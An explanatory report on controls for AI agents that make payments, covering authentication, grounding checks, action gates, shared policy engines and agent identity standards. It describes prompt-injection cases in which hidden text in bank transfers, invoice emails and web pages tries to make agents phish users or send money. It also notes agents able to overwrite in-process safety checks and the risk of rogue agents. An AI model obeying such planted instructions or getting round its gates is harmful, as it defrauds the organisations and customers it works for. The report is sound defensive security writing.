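# Reusable controls for AI agents: authentication, grounding checks and action gates

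## What are authentication, grounding checks and action gates for?

Authentication, grounding checks and action gates are controls on AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools. Authentication verifies which agent is calling a service. A grounding check tests whether the source documents for an agent's statement support it. An action gate intercepts an action the agent proposes and either allows or blocks it. All three work outside the model, so a company can build them once and use them for many agents. Companies need them because an agent's output can move money, delete files or send mail before any person has read it.

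People use "agent" for nearly anything with a language model in it. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum playbook for companies, offers a workable test: a system is automation if someone has scripted every step in advance, and an agent may be the right tool if people can state the goal and the limits but not the steps. A script that pays every approved invoice on the 30th is automation. A program told to keep suppliers paid is an agent if it works out for itself whose emails to open, which contract to look up and when to pay.

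### What happens when an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs other software around it. For an agent that pays suppliers, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a short description in words. One might be "send payment", with blanks for the amount, the receiving account and the invoice number.
2. The model reads its instructions and whatever material it has collected, and writes out a tool call: a structured request to run one function with particular values.
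3. An ordinary program around the model picks the request out of the text and passes it to the payment service, together with a credential, meaning a secret or signed object that serves as proof of identity or authority.
4. The payment service carries out the request. It normally receives none of the emails or reasoning that led up to it.
5. The result ("payment sent") goes back to the model as more text, and the model chooses the next step.

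The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), an identity-standards body's submission to the US standards agency, sums up this loop as plan, act, observe.

The gap between writing the request and carrying it out matters most here. Until the service acts, the payment is only text and is easy to discard. Afterwards the money is in somebody's account, where it is hard to recover and may require legal action to get back.

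If a chatbot shows the wrong account number, a person still has to act on it before any money moves. An agent that makes the same error sends the money itself. The error also affects the agent's next steps. After reading "payment sent", it may mark the invoice as settled and write to thank the supplier. This risk is fairly new. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation noted that a year earlier most people had encountered AI through chatbots with no access to tools.

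Most of the effort in authentication, grounding checks and action gates goes into consequential actions, which are those whose effects are costly, hard to reverse or felt by others. Paying someone is an example. Looking up a contract needs less scrutiny because it changes nothing.

### Prompt injection

Agents also read text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and all other material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

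In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test at the digital bank Bunq in which they sent a customer two cents by bank transfer, with instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the description field. When the customer later asked for recent transactions, the assistant read the description with the rest of the transaction data, and the instructions could turn its answer into a convincing phishing message. The attacker only had to send the transfer, without access to the customer's phone. This is a security company's account of its own work, but the weakness follows from how such assistants collect their context.

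Criminals have begun hiding instructions for AI agents in emails and web pages. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoice-fraud emails that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Most went to financial controllers, with invoices for around $88,000. The visible text was a familiar scam, with an invented reply chain and a 10% discount about to expire. The emails also contained an instruction that an email-reading agent could pick up, written in white, one-pixel text using special characters that people cannot see. A few months earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency.

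Models that ignored such text would help a great deal, but the OpenID Foundation argues that even a model that resists prompt injection perfectly remains a risk if it has too many privileges or uses credentials that nobody can audit. Such a model can also make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice.

### One payment, three controls

A company might use three agents: an intake agent that reads emails from suppliers, a contract agent that looks up the terms agreed with them, and a purchasing agent that pays. An email arrives from a regular supplier, or from someone using that supplier's name. The sender asks for the 48,000 euros for last month's delivery to be paid into a new bank account. The intake agent passes on the request, the contract agent adds the terms, and the purchasing agent drafts the payment.

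The request to change a supplier's bank details may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks. A fraudulent email can match an honest one word for word, and the fraudster may not need to hide an instruction in it, because lying to the intake agent can be enough.

**Authentication** verifies that a caller is the agent it presents itself as. In this case, it checks that the purchasing agent is the program calling the payment service, and for which principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts). The real agent is calling for the real company, so the payment passes. Authentication would have stopped an outsider's script posing as the purchasing agent. Deciding what the agent may do once the service knows its identity is a separate step, called authorization. Authentication of the agent also doesn't establish who wrote the email. Many companies lack even this check because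 they let agents log in as people, so their logs record the agents' actions as a person's. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group report that some private equity firms' AI assistants use partners' own credentials to read deal documents, and that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

**A grounding check** tests whether the cited context supports the claims in an output. The cited context is the documents, records or tool results that the output should be based on. The draft payment depends on the claims that the company owes the supplier 48,000 euros and that the new account belongs to the supplier. Suppose the contract and the delivery note support the amount, but the contract gives the old account number. If the contract is the cited context, the second claim fails. If the agent cites the email instead, the claim passes, because the email fully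 supports it. Since a grounding check tests support and not truth, somebody has to decide beforehand which documents count as evidence of who owns a bank account.

**An action gate** is a checkpoint outside the agent that allows, denies, rewrites or escalates a proposed action before it runs. Escalation means holding the action until a person or a stricter check has decided on it. For a payment, the gate checks whether this agent may send this amount to this account now. A rule might hold any payment to an account missing from the supplier register until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. A major advantage of such a rule is that it works without judging whether the email is fraudulent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom,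 calls for a similar control, as TechInformed reported. It says a human should approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

### Which control for which failure

The bogus bank account is one way the payment can go wrong. The table below lists six, each with the closest entry in the list of agent risks from OWASP, an open community of security specialists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the ten entries and gives a real incident for most of them.

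| Failure | Control meant to prevent it | What that control leaves open | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation: another program poses as the purchasing agent | Authentication | The genuine agent can still carry a fraudster's request | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| Stolen credential: a thief presents the purchasing agent's real one | Authentication, with credentials that expire quickly and work only for their holder | A thief who controls the agent itself, or who acts before the credential expires | Identity and privilege abuse |
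| Excess authority: the intake agent can also pay | Action gate, with separate permissions for each agent | Harmful actions within an agent's proper authority | Identity and privilege abuse; tool misuse |
| Unsupported claim: the contract agent reports an account number that the contract does not contain | Grounding check | A forged or outdated document that does support the claim | None directly; cascading failures comes closest |
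| Hijacked agent: hidden text makes the purchasing agent serve a thief | Action gate | Harm that stays inside the rules, such as a small payment to an approved supplier for goods nobody ordered | Agent goal hijack |
| Honest mistake: the purchasing agent pays an invoice twice | Action gate; a grounding check for misread figures | Mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for | Tool misuse, in part |

The controls match OWASP's list well where an attacker is involved and less well elsewhere. OWASP has no separate entry for an agent that gets a fact wrong without an attacker's involvement, though Sotiropoulos and colleagues do describe false signals spreading through automated pipelines with growing effect. The list covers accidental errors mainly under tool misuse, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts as well as poisoned inputs among its causes. This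 focus on attacks is reasonable for a security list, but a company that treated it as a full inventory of what can go wrong would probably underinvest in grounding checks.

Five OWASP entries have no separate row, and several of them describe ways a control can fail while appearing to work. Memory and context poisoning plants false material in what an agent remembers or reads, so a grounding check against that material will find support for false claims. Unexpected code execution can bypass the gate if the code an agent runs can reach the payment service directly. Human-agent trust exploitation occurs after escalation, when a confident, polished explanation persuades the human reviewer to approve the action. Supply-chain vulnerabilities are faults in a tool or component the agent depends on. Rogue agents covers misaligned or self-directed behaviour with no outside attacker, but the gate's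 role is much the same whether a thief or the agent itself initiated a harmful payment.

The list dates from December 2025 and, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), draws on more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. That makes it a good checklist, but it is much less useful as a guide to how often each failure happens.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principles behind these controls are about fifty years old. They date from when many users began to share one computer and the US Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on the same machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) worked out for the Air Force what that would require. He was most concerned about a malicious user with legitimate access who writes a program to get at everything else. Prompt injection creates a similar threat, because anyone who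 can send an agent an email can, in a loose sense, try to program it.

Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to reach. He required that it be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test. An action gate is a reference monitor for tool calls, and these three conditions carry over fairly directly. The purchasing agent must not be able to edit the gate's rules. It must also be unable to reach the bank except through the gate, so in practice only the gate holds the bank credential. The size condition is the hardest to meet when a gate relies on another large language model for its verdicts, since nobody can analyse such a model in the way Anderson had in mind.

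In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from the field's experience. They called one of them, complete mediation, the primary underpinning of a protection system: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They drew two consequences from it that matter for agents. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, so a gate is only as reliable as the authentication it depends on. Second, designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing the results of earlier checks, because authority changes. If the gate approved a supplier's account in March and the company dropped the supplier in June, the March approval must not let a payment through in July.

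Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. It is stricter than Anderson's rule, which would let an agent working for the finance director do whatever the director can do. Under least privilege, an agent that pays suppliers for the director gets only the privileges it needs to pay them. In the example, the intake agent can only read the mailbox, the contract agent can read contracts, and the purchasing agent can make payments but cannot alter the supplier register.

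Companies are tempted to do the opposite because one agent with access to everything is simpler to build. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, procurement and payment systems can combine under a single identity the duties that decades of financial controls have kept separate. Those controls exist so that the person who enters a new bank account is not the person who releases the money. Saltzer and Schroeder also described a principle for this, separation of privilege, which requires two keys held by different parties so that one deception is not enough to unlock a mechanism.

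However, dividing the work among three agents does not fully restore the separation. The intake agent cannot make payments, but its summary can lead the purchasing agent to make one. Security engineers call a program in the purchasing agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with real authority that is tricked into using it by a party without that authority. Least privilege limits what each agent can do directly, but it is much less effective at limiting what one agent can get another to do. OWASP's newer principle of "least agency" partly addresses this problem. The security company Aikido summarizes it as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. The company using the three agents therefore limits both which systems the purchasing agent can reach and how much it can do before it has to stop and ask.

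Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of information security but complete mediation had not thrived. That finding is newly relevant to agents, because a gate protects only the routes that pass through it. According to the OpenID Foundation, when an agent's connection to its tools switches from ordinary web requests to WebSocket, a continuous two-way channel, guardrails that inspect web requests can no longer examine the traffic.

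## Why share one control among many agents, and what does sharing risk?

A company with three agents can build an action gate for each, or build one gate and send every agent's tool calls through it. Sharing saves work and lets one security team write, test and correct the rules for all the agents, but a fault in the gate affects every agent that depends on it. How much the company gains or risks depends partly on where the gate is placed, because that determines who can bypass it and what information it has.

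### Where a control can sit

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. A developer can tell the purchasing agent never to pay an account that is missing from the supplier register. The model can then use everything the agent has read when it applies the rule. However, it may disregard the rule, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. In April 2026 Microsoft reported an internal test with 45 attacks and 15 legitimate requests. With the safety rules only in the prompt, the violation rate was 26.67%, or more than one attack in four. The test was small, it served to introduce a Microsoft product, and newer models may well do better. But a payment rule has to hold while somebody is trying to break it, so even a violation rate of a few percent is high.

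A developer can instead put the rule in ordinary code inside the agent's program, usually as a library that runs before each tool call. The Agent Governance Toolkit, a free package of controls for agents, runs its checks "in the same process" as the agent (Microsoft, 2026). A library can use the conversation, the earlier tool calls and the details of the proposed payment, and instructions in an email can't override its rules. But a developer can forget to connect it to one of the tools. An agent that can run its own code may also be able to overwrite the library, because they share memory. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) argue that this weakness comes from where such controls run, so fixing individual bugs will not remove it. They work for a company with a competing design, but their argument seems right for any agent that can change its own running program.

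A gateway is a separate program that tool calls pass through on their way to a service. The agent cannot edit it, and if only the gateway holds the bank credential, the agent cannot go around it either. An administrator can still create a way around it, for instance by giving an agent a direct connection for a test and forgetting to remove it. A gateway also has less information than a library. It receives the call, but it receives the emails that led to it only if the agent's program sends them, and a hijacked program could send a false version. The extra delay is modest. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* reports that the toolkit takes under 0.1 milliseconds to check a rule inside the agent's process, and that exchanges between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for verifying signatures and crossing the network.

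The last place to put the control is the service that receives the call, such as the bank. No agent can skip the bank's checks, because the bank moves the money. But the bank receives little more than a credential, an amount and an account number. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that has a credential for the chat service Slack. The agent can safely use it to post a meeting summary, but the credential becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document, and Slack receives the same credential in both cases. Each service also checks only the calls it receives. To apply one rule everywhere, the company would have to add it to the bank, the mail server and the contract archive, some of which the company may not own.

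The controls that are hardest to skip tend to have the least information. A company can reasonably put rules that need context in a library and enforce hard limits, such as a maximum payment, at a gateway or in the service itself.

### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers divide a gate into a decision point, which decides whether an action may run, and an enforcement point, which forwards or blocks the call. The two can be in different places, so all the agents can share one decision point, with one set of rules, while a separate enforcement point sits in front of each service.

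This arrangement fails if the enforcement point ignores the verdict. In sample code published by Microsoft, the agent's program checks a database query with the toolkit, and a line later it stops if the verdict wasn't "allowed". The developer has to write that second step. Without it, the toolkit would return a denial, which the log would record, but the query would still run. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore object to any design in which the agent's side controls whether a verdict is requested and whether it is enforced. They want the control on the only path to the action, an old principle called complete mediation.

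### A worked case: the Agent Control Specification

Sharing a decision point is hard because teams build their agents with different frameworks (ready-made software for running an agent's loop of steps), and each framework has its own way of attaching checks. Microsoft points out that a company using several frameworks has to rewrite the same policy for each one, and that its security team has no single place to write or audit the rules.

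On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) as its answer. ACS is an open format with working software that is now part of the toolkit. Its name is easy to confuse with that of another project. Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* notes that a separate Agent Control Standard, which began at the security company Zenity, had launched six days earlier with the same initials.

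ACS starts from a common description of whatever an agent is about to do. It defines eight moments at which the agent's program asks for a verdict: the start and end of a session, the arrival of a request, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and the release of the final answer. For a payment, the moment that matters most is just before the tool call. The program then submits a record in a fixed format, which contains:

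- the proposed action and its values, such as the amount and the receiving account
- the name of the tool and any security labels attached to it
- the results of checks that have already run, which could include a grounding check
- a "snapshot" of the wider situation, such as the agent's role, its earlier tool calls and any approvals

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists five possible verdicts. "Allow", "deny" and "escalate" have their usual meanings. "Warn" lets the action run but records a concern, and "transform" replaces the action with an altered version, for example one without confidential text. ACS only produces the verdict, and the program that runs the agent has to enforce it.

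A shared action format, which OpenAgentFlow also has, lets one rule apply to agents that have nothing else in common. In Microsoft's demonstration, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. A Python program and a JavaScript program load the same rule file, submit the same message to an outsider and receive the same denial. The company with the three agents could likewise write its rule about unregistered bank accounts once and apply it to the purchasing agent and any agent that later gains the ability to make payments.

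ACS keeps no memory between calls. The same rules, record and results from any other checks always produce the same verdict, so an engineer can reproduce a bad decision and find its cause. But the agent's program has to supply the relevant history every time. For example, a rule against emailing outsiders after reading a confidential file cannot work for one team's agent if its program leaves earlier tool calls out of the record, even though that agent uses the same rule file as the others.

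The rules are kept in files outside the agents. The Microsoft developers who wrote the sample code strongly preferred to put security rules in version-controlled files, where each change is recorded, rather than scatter them through the agents' code. A company can then work out which rules applied when a disputed payment went through, and return to an earlier set if a change goes wrong. The company must also choose how the toolkit resolves conflicts between rules. The toolkit can let any denial win, let any permission win, follow the rule with the highest priority, or prefer the rule written most specifically for that agent.

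Every verdict produces a log entry with the same fields, including the decision, a reason code and the policy that applied. By default, entries omit personal data, the model's output and the details of the tool call. This protects privacy, but an investigator who wants the account number on a suspicious payment will need another source. The log also records attempted actions, not their outcomes, as Microsoft acknowledges, so an entry marked "allowed" doesn't mean the bank completed the payment. Microsoft's draft standard, the *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, describes a log with cryptographic links between entries, which would expose later tampering.

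The rules can also be enforced outside the agent's own program. Aviatrix, a network security vendor, offers software that translates an ACS policy file into firewall rules, so an agent that ignores its policy still cannot reach a forbidden tool. This is a good use of a shared format, although a firewall is poorly suited to telling a genuine payment from a fraudulent one. Microsoft still labels ACS a public preview, and the format was at version 0.3.1-beta.

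### One gate or ten

The main objection to sharing a control is that it creates a single point of failure, a part whose fault endangers everything that depends on it. For example, suppose a company has ten purchasing agents, all of them receive the same fraudulent request for 48,000 euros, and a gate misses such a request 5% of the time.

| Result | One shared gate | Ten independent gates |
|---|---|---|
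| At least one agent pays | 5% | 40% |
| Three or more agents pay | 5% | 1.2% |
| All ten agents pay | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Average number of bad payments | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The chance that all ten gates hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one fails. The chance that all ten fail is 0.05^10.

The average loss is 24,000 euros in both cases, but sharing changes how the losses are spread. With the shared gate, the company loses nothing 19 times out of 20 and 480,000 euros the other time. With separate gates, it loses something much more often, but usually just one payment.

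The better design therefore depends on the kind of harm. If one failure does nearly all the damage, the shared gate is much safer. For example, if all ten agents can read the customer database, a thief who has one copy gains little from nine more. What matters then is the chance of at least one failure, which is 5% with the shared gate and 40% with separate gates. Separate gates are safer if simultaneous failures are far worse than the same number spread over time. A company that can absorb a loss of 48,000 euros may go bankrupt if it loses ten times as much in one night. If losses simply add up, the two designs are equal on average, and the quality of the gate matters more. One well-staffed team might reduce the shared gate's miss rate from 5% to 2%, which ten small teams would probably struggle to match.

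### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

The right-hand column of the table assumes that the ten gates fail independently. That is doubtful for gates that use language models to judge requests, even if each gate uses a different model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison and covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

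Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

The evidence closest to a grounding check comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

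independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen and the test deliberately included items on which people disagreed. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the human annotators' votes were considerably more independent than the models'.

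A company might hope to solve this by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers miss the same thing. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Two gates that each miss 5% of attacks will both miss the same attack 0.25% of the time if their errors are unrelated. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models by reading their internal activity for signs of whether they took a claim to be true. With one method of reading, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If the gates' errors were correlated to the same degree, both gates would miss about 2.0% of attacks when their models came from the same family and 1.5% when they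 came from different families. Using different families helps, but these rates are still roughly six to eight times the rate for unrelated errors. The benefit was less reliable in the study's own data. Pairs accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them with the first method, but 8.4% and 8.9% with a second. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

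If gate failures are correlated, ten separate gates can offer much less protection against a collective failure than the table suggests. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten gates behave as one and a 70% chance that they behave independently, which makes the correlation between any two 0.3. The chance that at least one fails drops from 40% to 30%, but the chance that all ten fail rises from one in 10 trillion to 1.5%.

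Even 1.5% could be too low, because correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails together, as Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model predicted 2.3% from the pairwise correlations. The exact ratio deserves little weight because 17 problems is a small sample and a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern.

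Letting the models vote does little to solve the problem. On a benchmark of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

All these studies used exam questions, forecasts or judgements about text. None tested attacks on action gates, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. Their results still mean that anyone who counts ten model-based gates as ten separate defences needs evidence that they are separate. A gate that looks up an account in the supplier register is more likely to be an independent check, because it does not interpret the email.

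### Outages

A shared gate can also stop working. When it is unavailable or cannot decide, it either blocks actions (fails closed) or lets them run (fails open). Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* fails closed. It returns a denial if an error occurs while it evaluates a rule, and it blocks the action if an escalation has no approver available.

Failing closed is usually right for payments. If the gate failed open, an attacker who overloaded it would release all ten agents from control at once. As Dobrin and Chmiel observe, failing closed turns such an attack into an outage instead of a bypass, though the outage is still a problem. A gate that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If ten agents share it, they all stop during the same nine hours. With separate gates, each agent loses the same amount of time, but when one stops, the others can usually carry on.

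Whether to block or allow actions when the shared gate is down can vary by action. A payment to a supplier can normally wait until the afternoon, and looking up a public delivery schedule can go ahead without the gate. Blocking an agent that freezes stolen bank cards is itself harmful, so that agent needs a simple local rule to fall back on. Running several copies of the decision point makes outages rarer but doesn't protect against a bad rule, because every copy loads the same file.

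A missing rule file can be worse than a failed evaluation. The toolkit denies an action when evaluation fails, but Microsoft warns that it allows every action by default if nobody has loaded any policies. A developer can install it, forget the rule files and still see a dashboard that shows the agent as governed. The remedy is a strict mode, which blocks any action that no rule explicitly permits.

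### A wrong rule that reaches every agent

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists correctly formed but overly permissive policies among its remaining risks. Suppose an employee means to require approval for payments above 10,000 euros but types 100,000. The gate enforces the rule as written, so the request for 48,000 euros goes through without approval, as does every similar request to every agent that shares the rule. An overly strict rule is easier to notice because it prompts complaints, which an overly permissive one does not. For example, if a single denial is enough to block a request and someone writes a denial too broadly, all payments stop and suppliers start to call.

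A shared rule can also miss some of the agents it is meant to cover. The toolkit gives agents identifiers that begin with "did:mesh" in its Python and .NET versions and "did:agentmesh" in three others. Microsoft explains that a rule written for one prefix does not match agents with the other. A team that tested a new restriction only on its Python agents would see it work and could easily assume it covered the rest.

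Companies can limit the damage by applying a new rule to one agent first and by replaying known good and bad payments against it before release. The replay is a meaningful test because ACS gives the same verdict for the same inputs. Central control also speeds up repairs when a new kind of invoice fraud appears, because one change protects every agent that shares the gate. If ten teams each had to make that change separately, an agent would stay exposed until its own team had finished.

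It also makes sense to keep one limit that does not depend on the shared rules. If the bank caps the company's payments at 100,000 euros a day, only two of the ten fraudulent payments go through that day, even if the shared gate approves them all. The company loses 96,000 euros instead of 480,000, provided somebody notices the fraud before the next morning.

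## How can a service verify which agent is calling?

A payment service may have a rule that only the purchasing agent can pay suppliers. The rule is useless if any program can call itself the purchasing agent, so the service needs proof of who is calling. A digital signature that only the real agent can produce is good proof. Before setting up signatures, a company has to decide what the name "purchasing agent" refers to.

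### What the name refers to

An agent's identity can refer to any of these:

- the model, which an AI company may also rent to thousands of other customers
- the agent software, meaning the program around the model with its instructions and tools
- an instance, which is one running copy of that software
- the organisation that runs the agent and answers for it

Distinguishing between an agent's instance, its software, its model and the company running it matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a company runs ten instances of its purchasing agent, and one of them reads a malicious email and starts paying a thief. An engineer who can identify that instance can stop it and leave the other nine working. If the cause is a bug in the software, all ten have to stop. A fault in the model could also affect the company's intake and contract agents if they use the same model. The bank handling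 the payments may only care which company is responsible.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which treats an agent as a running program that consults a model. AIMS gives an identifier and credentials to the program, not the model. A company can therefore replace the model without changing the agent's identity, but a service that needs to know which model is choosing the payments must receive that information in an extra field.

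### Why an API key is weak evidence

Many services identify callers by an API key, a long secret string that a developer copies into an agent's settings. If ten purchasing agents share a key, a payment service can't identify which one sent a request, and its log shows only that one of them used the key. Cancelling the key also stops all ten agents.

The company could give each instance its own key, but that would solve only part of the problem. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, points out that anyone who obtains an API key can use it, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The keys also tend to give broad access and stay valid for a long time. Kasselman and colleagues call API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

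Letting an agent log in as an employee is even worse, and NIST describes it as a common pattern. This is a particular problem in finance and health care, where an organisation may later need to prove who carried out a transaction.

API keys seem to be very common among agent tools. IAMDevBox, a website about identity software, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. The analysis found that 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, a more modern system. These figures are second-hand and describe published code, not servers in use. They also don't show how many servers lack authentication, because an API key is still a check, though a weak one, and the remaining 38.5% (assuming the two groups don't overlap) could include servers with other checks as well as servers with none.

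### How a signed request works

A stronger scheme gives each instance a pair of keys. The agent uses the private key to sign its requests and never sends that key to anyone. A service can check the signature with the matching public key, but can't use the public key to make a new signature. For a payment, the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues describe goes roughly like this:

1. The platform that runs the agent checks the program. It collects evidence such as which software is running, where it is running and who deployed it. Engineers call this attestation. One piece of evidence may be enough for a low-risk agent, while an agent that moves money may need several independent ones, including evidence from security hardware.
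2. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the platform issues an identity token, a small signed file that links the instance's identifier to its public key. The token expires soon, and the platform can repeat its checks before it issues another.
3. The model proposes a payment. The program around the model creates a proof token for this request and signs it with the private key. The model never has access to the key, so a malicious email can't trick it into revealing the key.
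4. The payment service receives the request with both tokens, and checks them before it does anything else.

The table shows what the two tokens might contain for a request sent at 14:05. The values are invented, and engineers use the short names in brackets.

| Token | Field | Sample value | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity token, signed by the platform | Issuer (iss) | The company's identity service | It trusts this issuer, and the issuer's signature is valid |
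| Identity token | Subject (sub) | spiffe://company.example/purchasing/run-4821 | Its rules let this caller request payments |
| Identity token | Confirmation key (cnf) | The instance's public key | This key verifies the signature on the proof token |
| Identity token | Expiry (exp) | 14:30 | The time has not passed |
| Proof token, signed by the agent | Audience (aud) | The payment service | The agent made the proof for this service |
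| Proof token | Expiry (exp) | 14:06 | The time has not passed |
| Proof token | Token identifier (jti) | 9c41e7 | No earlier request used this identifier |
| Proof token | Hash of the identity token (wth) | b83f02... | The hash, a short fingerprint of a file, matches the identity token that came with the request |

The audience check protects the company if one of its other services is compromised. When the purchasing agent looks up a contract, it also sends a proof token to the contract archive. A thief who controls the archive could copy that token, but the payment service would reject it because the token's audience is the archive.

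The reuse check guards against a thief who copies a genuine payment request and sends it again to have the payment made twice. The service has to store each token identifier until the token expires. If it receives 100 requests a second and proof tokens last one minute, that means only about 6,000 identifiers at a time. If the company runs several copies of the payment service, they have to share the list of identifiers, or the thief can send the request to a copy that hasn't received it.

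None of the fields in the table contains the amount or the receiving account. A program that handles the request on its way to the service might therefore be able to change 4,800 euros to 48,000 without invalidating the proof. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, in which the agent also signs a fingerprint of the request's content, so any change to the amount invalidates the signature. This seems clearly worth the extra work for payments.

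Agents can also authenticate when they open a connection. In mutual TLS, an extension of the encryption that protects ordinary websites, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. This is simpler than signing each request and works well when the agent connects directly to the service. It works less well with a gateway, which ends the agent's connection and opens its own, so the service verifies the gateway instead of the agent. A signature attached to the request can pass through the gateway intact, but an attacker can copy and resend a signed request more easily than they can reuse an open connection, so the expiry, audience and reuse checks matter.

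### SPIFFE, OAuth, OpenID Connect and MCP

Most of this technology predates AI agents. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) covers the first two steps above. It defines a format for names, which the sample identifier follows, and a way to issue credentials to running programs. The company decides how precise the names are. A name ending in "purchasing" would identify the software, and adding "run-4821" narrows that to one instance.

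OAuth deals mainly with permission. For example, it lets a person allow an app to read their calendar without giving the app their password. A separate authorization server issues an access token, which the app presents to the calendar service. OAuth 2.1 is a draft update of the standard. OpenID Connect adds to OAuth a standard way to tell an application who has signed in.

For one payment, a company could use OpenID Connect to establish that the finance director started the task, SPIFFE to identify the agent instance carrying it out, and an OAuth token to let that instance request payments. Identifying the agent doesn't establish how the director delegates authority to it.

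Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth 2.1 to agent tools. The rules date from 28 July 2026, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, described them as current in September. Authorization is optional under these rules, so a tool server can comply with MCP and accept calls from anyone. A server that does support authorization over the web should follow these requirements:

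- The agent's program sends an access token with every request, and never puts it in the web address.
- The server checks that the authorization server issued the token for this particular server, and rejects tokens that are invalid or have expired.
- The server does not pass the token on to another service.

These rules do not apply to tools that run as local programs. Those tools take their credentials from their environment, such as the machine's settings.

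The rules include the audience and expiry checks from the table, but they don't require the agent to prove that it holds a key. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that requests made with a stolen token appear legitimate to the server. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties an access token to a key so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

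The MCP rules also work better for identifying software than for identifying individual running copies of it. Under their preferred registration method, the agent's program identifies itself with a web address where its developer has published a description of it. Every copy of the program can use the same address, so a server that follows the rules exactly may be able to identify the software but unable to distinguish the hijacked purchasing agent from the other nine.

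### The state of the standards in December 2026

In February, NIST began by asking the public what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) also asked whether that identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

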